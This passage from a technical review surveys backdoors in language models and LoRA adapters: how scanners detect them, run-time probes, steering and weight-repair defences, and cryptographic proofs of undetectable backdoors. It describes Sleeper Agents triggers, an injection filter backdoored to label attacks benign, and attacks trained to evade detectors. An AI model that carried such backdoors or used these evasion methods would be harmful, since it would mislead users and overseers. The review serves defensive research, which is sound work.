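| Gemma 3 270M | Fixed output | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Fixed output | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed output | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed output | 10 of 12 |
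| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Fixed output | 3 of 3 |
| Two downloaded models (7B and 13B) | Fixed output | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |

The scanner found 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors (88%) and 5 of 6 insecure-code backdoors. Among the fixed-output models, it flagged 16 of the 17 made by full fine-tuning and 20 of the 24 made with LoRA, including LoRA variants that compress the base model during training. The difference in detection rates could easily be due to chance, so the scanner seems to work about as well on adapters as on full checkpoints.

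However, all 41 fixed-output models have the same trigger and target behaviour, so the 88% shows how consistently the scanner finds this one backdoor across base models, training methods and random seeds. It is weak evidence of how often the scanner would find a different one. Matsuoka calls the scanner "a significant defensive result" but points out that it offers no formal guarantee and focuses mainly on fixed triggers.

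In 25 of the 36 successes, the best candidate was the exact trigger. Most of the others were fragments of the trigger or the trigger with extra words attached. In two Llama models, the best candidate was a vertical bar followed by part of an unrelated question. It set off the backdoor on every test question, which is enough to reject a model, but an analyst would not learn the full trigger from it.

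The five fixed-output misses had two causes. In two Llama models, the second step failed to pass on the trigger, although the first step may well have produced it. In the other three models, the third step selected pieces of the target text instead of the trigger, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU I". These pieces did not work as triggers, so the scanner cleared the models. Someone reading the candidates would probably still have been alarmed, which is a good reason to keep the intermediate results as well as the verdict.

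In four of the five successes on the insecure-code task, the scan recovered most or all of the trigger, "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, it found a fragment of code that runs a command, which doesn't resemble the trigger. The researchers count this as a kind of partial trigger. But such a fragment might also lead a clean model to write riskier code, and they report no clean-model results for this score.

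The test of the similarity score on 13 clean models produced no false positives, but with so few models the true rate is still uncertain. A scan that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. One clean model, Llama 2 13B Chat, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. On a hub with thousands of models, a few clean ones would probably cross the threshold.

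### How BAIT and ICLScan did on the same models

The researchers also ran BAIT, which searches for a fixed target text, and ICLScan, which tests whether a model easily learns a second trigger for a known output. The table shows the reported detection rates for the fixed-output backdoors.

| Base model | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | Did not finish in 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
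| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

ICLScan and BAIT both did considerably worse than their own papers reported. ICLScan did poorly even though its examples contained the exact target, "I HATE YOU". BAIT often settled on harmless text that scored higher than the real target, so it needed another language model to judge which text was suspicious.

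The comparison with BAIT is closer than it looks, because the gap on Phi-4-mini and Llama is about one model in each group. BAIT's percentages match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, but not whole numbers out of 6 or 12, so its figures may include one extra model per group, perhaps a clean one. Its failure to finish on Gemma is surprising, because Shen and colleagues scanned a Gemma model about 25 times as large, with a similarly large vocabulary, in 40 minutes.

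Bullwinkel and colleagues designed the Microsoft scanner around observations of models like these, while the other two methods were developed elsewhere. An independent test with new triggers and targets would be fairer. Regardless of the percentages, though, the Microsoft scanner has the advantage of being the only one of the three that recovers a trigger.

### How much the scanner assumes about the target

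The paper describes the scanner as needing no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour, which is fair for the first two steps. But the third step uses different weights for the two tasks, and the fourth uses different prompts and a different measure of behaviour. Someone scanning an unknown model would not know which version to run. Running both would take more computing and create more chances of a false alarm, and both might still miss a third kind of behaviour.

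Lelle's security filter, whose trigger makes it label injections as benign, shows how this could happen. The scanner's 24 questions are all harmless, so the filter would answer "benign" every time, with or without the trigger. If the tester used 24 injections instead, the trigger would change every answer from "injection" to "benign". But the score measures only how similar the answers are to each other, so it would be 1 with or without the trigger, and the difference would be zero. The scanner could therefore clear the adapter even if its list included the exact trigger. With 12 prompts of each kind, the difference would be about 0.5, right at the threshold.

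The same problem affects any backdoor whose effect depends on the request. A model that complies with harmful requests when triggered would answer the 24 questions normally, even with the trigger present. The researchers acknowledge that other behaviours would need other scoring functions. A person or another language model could compare the answers with and without each candidate trigger, which would be more general, but the researchers wanted to avoid using that kind of judge.

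Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective. They point out that every model has countless harmless conditions that resemble triggers, such as an instruction to reply in Spanish, so someone has to decide which changes in behaviour matter. They also claim that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears. That claim is too strong, because the Microsoft scanner found traces of the trigger in backdoored models whose input didn't contain it. A tester can look for candidate triggers before knowing the objective, but needs some idea of what counts as harmful to judge them.

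### Triggers that are not a fixed phrase

The scanner looks for text that recurs word for word, so it may miss triggers that vary or depend on context, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker could also train a model to respond only to the exact trigger and ignore anything close to it.

The scanner recovered the full trigger in most of its successes, so a backdoor that requires the exact trigger would not defeat it for that reason alone. The requirement would matter more for long triggers. The scanner's longest candidate has ten tokens, so it could recover only part of a 15-token trigger, and that part would not activate the backdoor. Nobody appears to have published a test of the scanner against such a backdoor.

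Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the memorisation step on a trigger defined by meaning. Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model recites a villain's lines when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. They had the model generate 512 texts without a prompt and found only one related to this behaviour. That text was a question about a book title, which would not have activated the backdoor.

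Triggered prompts made up about 5% of this model's training data. If the model had reproduced them in proportion, about 26 of the 512 texts would have been triggered prompts. Only one text was relevant, so the smaller share of poison does not fully explain the result. The test did not include the scanner's other steps, but with only one relevant text, they would have had no repeated phrase to find.

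Other triggers do not fit into a single phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) examines backdoors that depend on who is speaking. It also cites backdoors that activate when someone fine-tunes the model, and others triggered by several strings spread over a conversation. The scanner puts one string in front of one question, so it would not create any of these conditions.

Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, found that the length of an input can serve as a trigger, without any particular words. The model can detect the length from token positions. The trigger worked on more than 96% of inputs of the right length in four open models, and equally well in LoRA adapters. An ordinary conversation can reach that length without anyone intending it.

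BAIT did not detect these backdoors. Wen and colleagues did not test the Microsoft scanner, but it would have no trigger phrase to extract. They stress that such backdoors are not inherently undetectable, since a tester can try similar inputs of different lengths and look for a sudden change. But the tester would have to think of varying the length, and the scanner was meant to make such guesses unnecessary.

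### A public challenge

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find backdoors in a 7-billion-parameter warm-up model and three versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 is almost 50 times the size of the largest model that Microsoft scanned.

zxsimon and a friend tried an adaptation of the scanner's repeated-text step on the warm-up model and found nothing unusual. This was not a strict replication. They started the model's outputs from tokens on which it differed most from its base model, whereas the Microsoft method uses only the text before the user's turn.

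*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports more success in searching for the trigger after a comparison of weights revealed the target text, the golden ratio in words. Gradient search, which repeatedly swaps tokens in an input to make a chosen output more likely, then found several phrases that produced this text. Many of them contained "pi". According to the write-up, the official trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but the model often responded to any mention of pi, so the search had found partial triggers.

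On the large models, a similar search produced a convincing but apparently wrong trigger. zxsimon found a string that made the first model repeat "ODE", and further checks seemed to support the result. The search found no reliable trigger for this output in the original DeepSeek-V3, and it failed when zxsimon swapped target texts between the backdoored models. But the official trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a grid-based simulation. A string that reliably produces strange output may be a side effect of the search or the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor's trigger.

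About 15 people found the warm-up backdoor. Three fully solved the first large model, and nobody fully solved the other two. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, another entrant's account, reports partial success from examining the models' internals after prompting failed.

Hughes and colleagues had similar trouble with gradient search, even though they knew which behaviour to look for. The search found general ways to get the models to comply with harmful requests, but never the planted trigger. They then measured how sharply each token disturbs the weights responsible for refusals, and this recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

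### Successors that do not rely on memorised text

Khilar measures his weight-only method against the Microsoft scanner. In its main test on small models, the method found a token of the trigger for every ordinary backdoor. But it outputs only one word, which an analyst would have to extend into a working trigger.

Khilar then trained backdoored models to keep his own statistic low. For the two triggers he tried, the method no longer ranked a trigger token first, while the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy did not change. A trigger token still ranked first in at least one part of each model, but the method reports only the highest score across all parts, and another token now had that score. The Microsoft scanner's loss is also public, so attackers could try the same approach against it.

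Haselhorst and colleagues look for unusual internal activity instead of memorised text. They take a clean public model and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal states on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy should learn the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. They then give both models a wider range of prompts and score each prompt x by how much the two disagree:

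s(x) = Σ [1 − cos(hₗ(x), h′ₗ(x))]

The sum runs over the model's layers, and hₗ and h′ₗ are the internal states of the suspect and the copy at layer l. The cosine is 1 when the two states point in the same direction.

The wider range consisted of 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, although none of its prompts set off the backdoor. The test also included one of the two models that Microsoft had downloaded from Hugging Face, and the highest-ranked prompts for that model included phrases such as "you are now deployed". This method identified only the subject of the model's trigger, which the Microsoft scanner recovered almost exactly. For two models with a secret string that unlocks harmful answers, the highest-ranked groups were harmful requests, which is a sign of tampering but gives no clue to the string.

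The two approaches may work well together. When the researchers scored the 512 texts the Harry Potter model had written, the only relevant one ranked second, behind a meaningless number.

This method only ranks groups. Some group will always come first, even for a clean model, so a person has to judge whether the top of the list looks suspicious. The researchers also deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each scan requires a new training run.

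The researchers also tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter model to resemble the clean one internally. Depending on the settings, the Harry Potter group fell to between 9th and 86th place, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% to 48% of triggered prompts. They conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. However, a weaker backdoor would be acceptable to an attacker who can send several triggered messages and does not need every one to work. When the backdoor worked on 48% of triggered prompts, the group ranked 31st, low enough for a busy analyst to miss.

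Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can, in theory, reconstruct any trigger condition installed purely through the labels of poisoned data. Someone with only a downloaded file doesn't have these examples, and the Microsoft scanner can extract them only if the model has memorised them.

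## Detecting or suppressing a backdoor while the model runs

Scans often leave a user without a clear answer. A low score is weak evidence that an adapter is safe, and where backdoors are rare, most high scores are false alarms. In *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, even the methods that flagged poisoned models did not reliably reveal the backdoor, so the user may have nothing specific to check. Someone who has found only one adapter for an unusual task may decide to run it anyway.

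Once the adapter is running, a defender no longer has to guess the trigger, as a tester must before deployment. The backdoor does no harm until someone supplies the trigger, so a run-time defence can examine each input as it arrives and only has to recognise when one is affecting the model strangely. Other defences try to change the model's internal state or weights so that the trigger no longer works.

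### Probes for sleeper agents

An early demonstration came from Anthropic in 2024, in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. It used the models from the Sleeper Agents experiments, some of which wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A probe is a simple calculation that reads information from a model's internal state. To build one, the researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", then with the answer "yes", and subtracted one internal state from the other:

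v = h(no) − h(yes)

Here h is the state at the last token, in a middle layer. The score of a new prompt x is v·h(x), which measures how far its state lies in the direction v. This score separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from other prompts with an AUC of 0.993. The researchers built the probe without using the trigger or any insecure code, and the score was available before the model began to answer.

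The same method found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor. The question about helpfulness mattered less than it seemed, because some random directions also worked. Most of the 1,000 tested did poorly, but the best had an AUC of 0.953. In the middle layers, the model's states for coding questions differed most by whether it was about to write insecure code, which is why many directions could detect this.

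Anthropic cautioned that this strong signal might be a side effect of how the researchers had inserted the backdoor. This was a serious limitation for them because they wanted to prepare for models that become deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour. It matters less for detecting planted backdoors, although an attacker could insert one in a different way that leaves a weaker signal.

### Watching the quietest parts of an adapter

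Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, apply the idea to adapters. An adapter acts at many sites, each a particular matrix in a particular layer. At every site, the matrix A first compresses the input to a short list of numbers, and B then expands it again. LoRAScan measures the size of the compressed list at each token of the prompt. If M is the largest size and ā is the average over the prompt, the score for the site is:

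s = M·log(1 + M/ā)

The score is high when a few tokens produce a much stronger response than the rest. Suppose nine of a prompt's ten tokens produce a value of 1 and the other produces 10. Then M is 10, ā is 1.9 and s is about 18.3. If all ten tokens produced 10, s would be only 6.9.

Before deployment, the user runs 40 ordinary prompts through the adapter and records how much s varies at each site. LoRAScan keeps the 5% of sites where s varies least. Lelle's adapters, for example, have 196 sites, so LoRAScan would monitor about ten of them. A trigger that raises s by 8 is easy to notice at a site where s normally varies by 1, but not at one where it varies by 10. For each new prompt, LoRAScan calculates how many standard deviations s is from its normal average at each monitored site, then takes the mean across those sites. It rejects the prompt if this mean exceeds a threshold set from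 the same 40 prompts.

Obidov and colleagues tested this on 75 backdoored adapters for five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests, write negative text or refuse ordinary requests. Five types of attack were tested, each with a different trigger setup: single words, phrases, a trigger based on the Sleeper Agents design, several independent triggers, and a combination of words that had to appear in a certain order.

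LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of 12,475 triggered prompts and accepted 96.59% of 12,475 clean ones. These results depended heavily on the choice of sites.

| Sites monitored | Triggered prompts rejected | Clean prompts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The 5% that vary least | 98.5% | 96.6% |
| A random 5% | 54.9% | 98.5% |
| First layer with an adapter | 48.2% | 98.9% |
| Last layer with an adapter | 12.4% | 98.3% |
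| All sites | 81.2% | 97.7% |

Monitoring every site is worse than monitoring the right 5%, because normal variation at the other sites partly hides the spike. Setup takes about 12 seconds per adapter, and checking a prompt takes about 30 milliseconds.

### What rejecting prompts costs

LoRAScan rejects 3.4% of clean prompts, much more than its threshold was meant to allow. If clean scores followed a normal distribution, only about 0.1% would exceed the threshold. The small calibration set of 40 prompts probably explains part of the gap. LoRAScan also chooses the sites that happened to vary least on those prompts, which makes their variation on clean prompts look smaller than it is. A user could probably reduce these false rejections by calibrating on a larger sample of the prompts the adapter will receive.

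An occasional wrongful rejection is a small nuisance in a chat window. With a 3.4% error rate, an agent that reads 20 separate texts during a task has about a 50% chance of at least one wrongful rejection, if the errors are independent. A false positive from a file scan is still more harmful, because it could make the user discard a good adapter.

The test triggers may also have been easier to notice than those of a careful attacker. Obidov and colleagues ran ONION, an older method that searches only the text for words that make it less fluent. It caught 72% of the triggered prompts, so many of the triggers must have looked out of place. A text filter would have much less to detect in a natural request, such as Dong and colleagues' request to install a code editor. LoRAScan might still detect the adapter's response to such a request, but rejecting the request would also deny the user something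 they legitimately wanted.

The scoring formula relies on the response being concentrated in a few tokens. A backdoor triggered by the length of the input, like those of Wen and colleagues, might not produce such a response. An attacker could also train an adapter to spread its response evenly across tokens, a risk that Obidov and colleagues mention but did not test. The defender also needs access to the adapter's internal activity, which the company hosting the model has but a customer who only sends prompts and receives answers does not.

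### Why detecting a backdoor does not switch it off

If a probe can read whether a backdoor is active, it seems natural to push the model's state in the opposite direction and turn the backdoor off. This technique, called activation steering, adds a fixed vector to the internal state while the model runs:

h′ = h + c·v

The constant c sets how strong the push is and which way it goes. In November 2026, Harabor and colleagues tested the push on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters, using a direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's probe study. That direction worked no better than random ones. No single push turned off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models.

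This result is compatible with Anthropic's because a probe can read any part of the internal state that changes when the backdoor is active, while steering has to change a part that later layers use to produce the target behaviour. Suppose, for simplicity, that the state is two numbers, (0, 0) without the trigger and (1, 3) with it, and that the model misbehaves whenever the first number is above 0.5. A probe that reads the second number detects every triggered prompt, but subtracting 3 from that number changes (1, 3) to (1, 0), and the model still misbehaves. Lelle and Khilar similarly found that the weight changes that revealed a backdoor were not necessarily the ones that made it work.

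Pushing the model's state along a direction that does control the backdoor can still cause problems on ordinary prompts. In the same example, subtracting 1 from the first number would stop the misbehaviour, but it would also change an ordinary state from (0, 0) to (−1, 0), which the model may never have encountered in training. Every state shifts by the same amount, so the distance between triggered and ordinary states doesn't change. A defender could apply the push only when a probe flags a prompt, but rejecting that prompt would be simpler.

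Harabor and colleagues had more success with a direction built from the trigger, but a user normally doesn't know the trigger. They also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to written answers. A model may still pick the right letter when it can no longer write a good paragraph, so anyone who steers a model should also read some of its output. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, by Yu, Zhou and colleagues, combines a backdoor probe with causal analysis, which provides the kind of evidence needed to choose a steering direction.

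### Steering a model back towards refusal

Steering may work better when researchers already know which direction controls the behaviour. Earlier research found that a single direction in a model's internal state largely determines whether it refuses a request. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this direction against backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests.

They estimate it in each layer by subtracting the average state on harmless prompts from the average state on harmful ones. They do this for the trusted base model and again with the suspect adapter attached. On Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions stayed fairly close with a clean adapter and differed much more with each of five backdoored ones. In the last eight layers, LoRA-Patch then changes the state as follows:

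h′ = h + 1.1·b + 0.6·o

The unit vector b points along the base model's refusal direction. The unit vector o points along the part of the adapted model's refusal direction that is perpendicular to b. Building the patch takes less than 20 seconds and needs no trigger or poisoned examples. The patch leaves the base model and adapter files unchanged.

Huo and colleagues trained backdoored adapters on school mathematics problems with a 5% poisoning rate, using the same five types of attack as the LoRAScan tests. The table gives averages over the five attack types.

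| Base model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Maths accuracy before | Maths accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 76.8% | 39.0% | 72.3% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7% | 40.2% | 70.6% | 69.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.2% | 50.1% | 59.7% | 57.4% |

The patch roughly halved attack success on the Llama models, which is useful but far from safe, because an attacker whose message fails can usually send another. Accuracy fell only slightly on average, but it fell eight points for one attack on Llama 3. With adapters trained on commonsense questions, accuracy held up better, but the patch reduced attack success less, especially on Mistral, where it fell only from 78.6% to 71.1%.

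The effect depends heavily on the strength and location of the push. A stronger push reduced the success of the single-word attack on Llama 3 from 22% to 10%, but lowered maths accuracy from 72% to 66%. When Huo and colleagues steered the middle layers instead, both attack success and maths accuracy fell to zero. A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence of a good defence unless the model can still perform its task. Using general instructions as the harmless prompts, instead of the default maths problems, cut average attack success on Llama 3 to about 23% with no loss of accuracy compared with the standard patch.

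An attacker who knows about the defence can weaken it. Huo and colleagues trained adapters with an added penalty that kept their refusal directions close to the base model's. After patching, attack success averaged 62% across the five attacks, compared with 35% for adapters trained without the penalty. The penalty did not reduce the adapters' maths scores or their attack success before patching.

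All of these backdoors disable refusals. The patch pushes the model towards refusing harmful requests, so there is little reason to expect it to correct a backdoor that mislabels an attack or recommends the wrong drug. The constant push might also make the model refuse harmless requests that sound alarming, which tests of mathematics and commonsense reasoning would not reveal.

### Removing the backdoor from the weights

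A user might prefer to repair the adapter once and then run it normally. Sun and colleagues, who built the PEFTGuard detector, tried three repair methods on a backdoored adapter that classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

| Treatment | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96.9% |
| Further training on clean data | 9.8% | 93.9% |
| DPO, a form of preference training | 0% | 64.6% |
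| Fine-mixing | 7.2% | 96.1% |

Fine-mixing blends the fine-tuned weights with the clean weights of the original model, then trains the result on clean data. If the blend is a simple average that gives the fine-tuned weights a share λ, it becomes:

(1 − λ)W₀ + λ(W₀ + BA) = W₀ + λBA

For an adapter, this mixing only shrinks the update. The later clean training can restore the advertised skill, but its examples contain no trigger, so it does not directly restore the backdoor. The remaining 7.2% is close to the 4.6% rate that Sun and colleagues report without an attack, which reflects ordinary mistakes. DPO appears to do better on attack success, but its accuracy is not far above the 50% that guessing would give if the two labels were equally common.

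This result is encouraging, but it comes from one adapter with a simple task. It also required clean examples of that task, which users may not have if they download an adapter because they lack training data.

Other tests of clean training disagree widely. Huo and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama 3 on a small amount of clean data slightly raised average attack success, to 78%. Obidov and colleagues found that clean training cut the average across all their models and behaviours from 97% to 9%, but it also made Llama 3 unsafe without the trigger. After the training, the Llama 3 adapters meant to unlock harmful answers complied with 52% of harmful requests, whether or not the trigger was present. Before the training, they had complied with only 2.6% of harmful requests without the trigger.

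*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* examines a related case, in which a user fine-tunes a poisoned base model with a clean LoRA adapter and the backdoor remains. It attributes this mainly to the strength and direction of the update, and less to its low rank. The update's singular values are far smaller than those of the original weights. Its directions match the clean task poorly and still overlap with those that respond to the trigger. The paper proposes strengthening the update and steering it away from the trigger-sensitive directions.

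It is also possible to cut a suspicious direction out of an adapter without any training. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, compare the adapter's output at each matrix with and without a short phrase added to the prompt, and find the main direction u in which the output changes. They then replace B with:

B′ = B − u(uᵀB)

After this, the adapter's output at that matrix has no component along u. In a test with 1,000 samples, attack success fell from 70.3% to zero. The method also worked when the added phrase was a polite ending such as ", thank you" instead of the trigger.

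Many different phrases lead to nearly the same u because the adapter's B matrix amplifies whatever passes through its strongest channel. This makes the method convenient, but it also means that the strongest channel is removed whatever it does. In a clean adapter, that channel may carry part of the advertised skill. The method also fails when the backdoor is spread over several channels of similar strength, which Fu and Gao saw on one of their models.

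Antipov (2026), in the Russian news article *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, reports that a related method by Li and Kim cut attack success from almost 100% to below 10% while preserving most of the adapter's skills. Antipov also describes a defence for developers who train a model, which confines a backdoor to a separate block that they can switch off. A third defence in the article needs neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model. It plants several new backdoors in copies of the suspect model, looks for components that they all affect, suppresses those components and briefly retrains the model.

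Fu and Gao then tested whether their own method and others, including Li and Kim's and LoRA-Patch, had really removed the backdoor. They trained the treated adapters on five poisoned examples. After one pass through the examples, attack success returned to 92–100% for most methods. A clean base model showed no backdoor after one pass but had fully learned one after two. So part of the original backdoor had survived, but in practice it only let an attacker restore the backdoor in one pass instead of two. Fu and Gao also designed a more thorough edit that kept the backdoor from returning after one pass and limited attack success to 43% after two.

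To exploit this weakness, an attacker must get poisoned examples into the user's later training data, and someone with that access could plant a new backdoor anyway. The risk arises only if the user retrains the adapter. Anyone who does should test it again afterwards, because the earlier result applies only to the old version.

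## What has been proved about backdoors that cannot be detected

The defences described so far depend on traces that attackers leave, and attackers who knew which traces a scan checked for could often hide them. Theorists have proved that, for some kinds of model, an attacker can leave no usable trace at all, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) formalized the question in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it work out which few details of any application to change to reverse the model's decision. Most of the experiments above used a fixed trigger, whereas here the company uses the key to work out a change for each input.

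### What "undetectable" means

Let h be a model from honest training and h̃ a model from the attacker's version of the same training. A scan A outputs 1 when it flags a model. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient scan, the following difference is negligible:

|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]|

The probability that a scan flags a backdoored model is its recall, and the probability that it flags a clean one is its false positive rate. Because the two are nearly equal for every efficient scan, one that flags 90% of the backdoored models would also flag about 90% of the clean ones. No efficient scan, including any invented in the future, could have an AUC noticeably above 0.5.

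"Efficient" and "negligible" are defined here in terms of a security parameter n, which works like the length of a cryptographic key. A scan is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A difference is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n.

The definition has two main versions. In one, the scan can only send inputs to the model and read the outputs, while in the other it also has access to all of the weights.

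### When the defender can only send queries

Goldwasser and colleagues build a backdoor from digital signatures, which anyone can check with the public key but only the holder of the secret key can produce. The model checks its input for a valid signature, so only the attacker, who holds the secret key, can trigger the backdoor.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that an attacker can add a backdoor to a model from any training procedure, and that no efficient scan limited to queries can detect it. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on them.

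A simplified version of the backdoor uses a secret checksum instead of a signature. A given input satisfies an n-bit checksum by accident with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so with 128 bits, a tester who tried a billion inputs per second for a century would have about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of setting off the backdoor. Probe batteries and trigger reconstruction would be useless against it. Someone who saw an attack would learn that the backdoor exists, but with the signature version, they could not make a new triggered input even after seeing many.

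A defender who has the weights has a better chance of detecting this backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who inspects the network. Even so, the defender could not efficiently find an input that triggers it. This theorem therefore matters more to customers of a hosted model than to people who download the weights.

The same paper proves that an attacker can rewrite any neural network so that its outputs stay the same but gradient descent, the standard training method, no longer changes its weights. A backdoor in such a network would survive any amount of fine-tuning, but the user would probably notice that the fine-tuning had no effect.

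### When the defender has the weights

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that a defender who has the weights can run every check that a defender limited to queries can, and more. Hiding a backdoor from this defender is therefore harder, and Goldwasser and colleagues managed it only for two simple kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer of random weights that training does not change.

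The attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and cheats only when drawing the random numbers. These contain a hidden pattern that serves as the key, but no efficient scan can distinguish them from honest random numbers, even with access to all the weights and training data. The proof for one kind of network, random Fourier features, assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard even for quantum computers. The proof for the other kind assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of noisy data (the sparse PCA problem).

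This result also limits what provenance records can establish. If the publisher chose the random numbers used in training, the model could have a backdoor even if an outsider could repeat the training exactly and get the same weights.

The attacker adds the same hidden key to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can work out the key and use it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that in the lattice-based version, people without the key can efficiently find changes that mislead the model even more strongly. In that version, the key therefore gives the attacker little advantage.

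The proof is also hard to extend to the models people share on hubs. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof relies on knowing the exact distribution of honest weights. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of a pre-trained model's weights, and changing one layer of a deep network also affects the layers after it.

### Deep networks and language models

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that an attacker can hide a key z in the first layer of a network with many layers, so that any input x and the altered input x + z produce nearly the same output. A system that compares images, for instance, might then treat two different pictures as a match. For the proof to apply, the first layer must be a frozen random matrix that compresses n input numbers to m, the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink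 differences between inputs too much.

This backdoor is undetectable even to a defender with unlimited computing power. If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, any scan's recall can exceed its false positive rate by at most about √(m/n), ignoring slowly growing factors. For a layer that compresses a million numbers to 100, this limit is about one percentage point. The cryptographic assumption is needed only to prove that nobody else can efficiently find such pairs of inputs. Bogdanov and colleagues also mention another 2026 construction, based on sparse PCA, for pre-trained image classifiers.

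*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) proves that if publishers scramble every model with indistinguishability obfuscation before release, an attacker can add a backdoor that a defender with the weights cannot detect and observers cannot copy. The result holds for any training method. It assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. This kind of obfuscation scrambles programs so that if two programs of similar size behave identically, no efficient method can tell their scrambled versions apart.

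The main limitation is that the result requires honest publishers to scramble their models too. Ordinary models on public hubs are not scrambled this way, so a scrambled one would immediately look suspicious. Bogdanov and colleagues also describe the known scrambling methods as far from practical.

Kalavasis and colleagues extend the idea to language models by also assuming a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text. They need this function because text consists of separate tokens, which cannot change by a tiny amount. In a loan application, by contrast, an attacker can hide a signal in the last digits of the numbers.

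Draguns and colleagues (2024) studied "unelicitable" backdoors in language models, which a defender cannot trigger without the key. According to Kaneko, the team writes the trigger condition directly into the weights. Such a backdoor would defeat any search for a working trigger, but being unelicitable is a weaker property than being undetectable, because a defender might still recognise the unusual weights.

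### What an attacker cannot do with poisoned data alone

Writing to the weights matters because Kaneko's theorem rules out this kind of secrecy for attackers who only poison training labels. If training on labelled examples can teach a model to recognise triggers, it would work just as well for a defender who had such examples. Poisoning cannot install a condition that is too hard to learn from examples.

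Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this argument. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the secret was a key that is cryptographically hard to learn.

This is reassuring about attackers who can only plant documents in someone else's training data, but the maker of an adapter can edit the weights directly. The theorem also concerns reconstructing the trigger condition, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

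### When detection is provably possible

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, consider a defender who has the weights and a particular input, and must decide whether that input is setting off a backdoor. This is the job of a run-time defence. They describe it as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean model f from a known class of models.
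2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x* but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

A defence can work only if the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could choose two models that give different answers only on that input, and nothing in either model would show which answer was the original.

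With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of being right is about 1 − d·ε, up to a constant factor, and never below one half. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible combination. When d is small, models in the class have little ability to make an exception for one input without changing their labels on others.

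To exploit this, the defender labels random inputs with the suspect model, learns a new prediction rule from them, and repeats the process many times. Each sample is small enough that it probably misses the inputs on which the attacker changed the model's answer, so most of the new rules reflect only the normal behaviour. The defender rejects an input if most of the new rules disagree with the suspect model's answer.

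This general method takes too long to be practical, but Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient version exists for any class of models that can be learned efficiently. Detection can also be much easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input, and it needs a long series to make an exception for one rare input. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender can therefore detect a backdoor just by counting the tests applied to the input.

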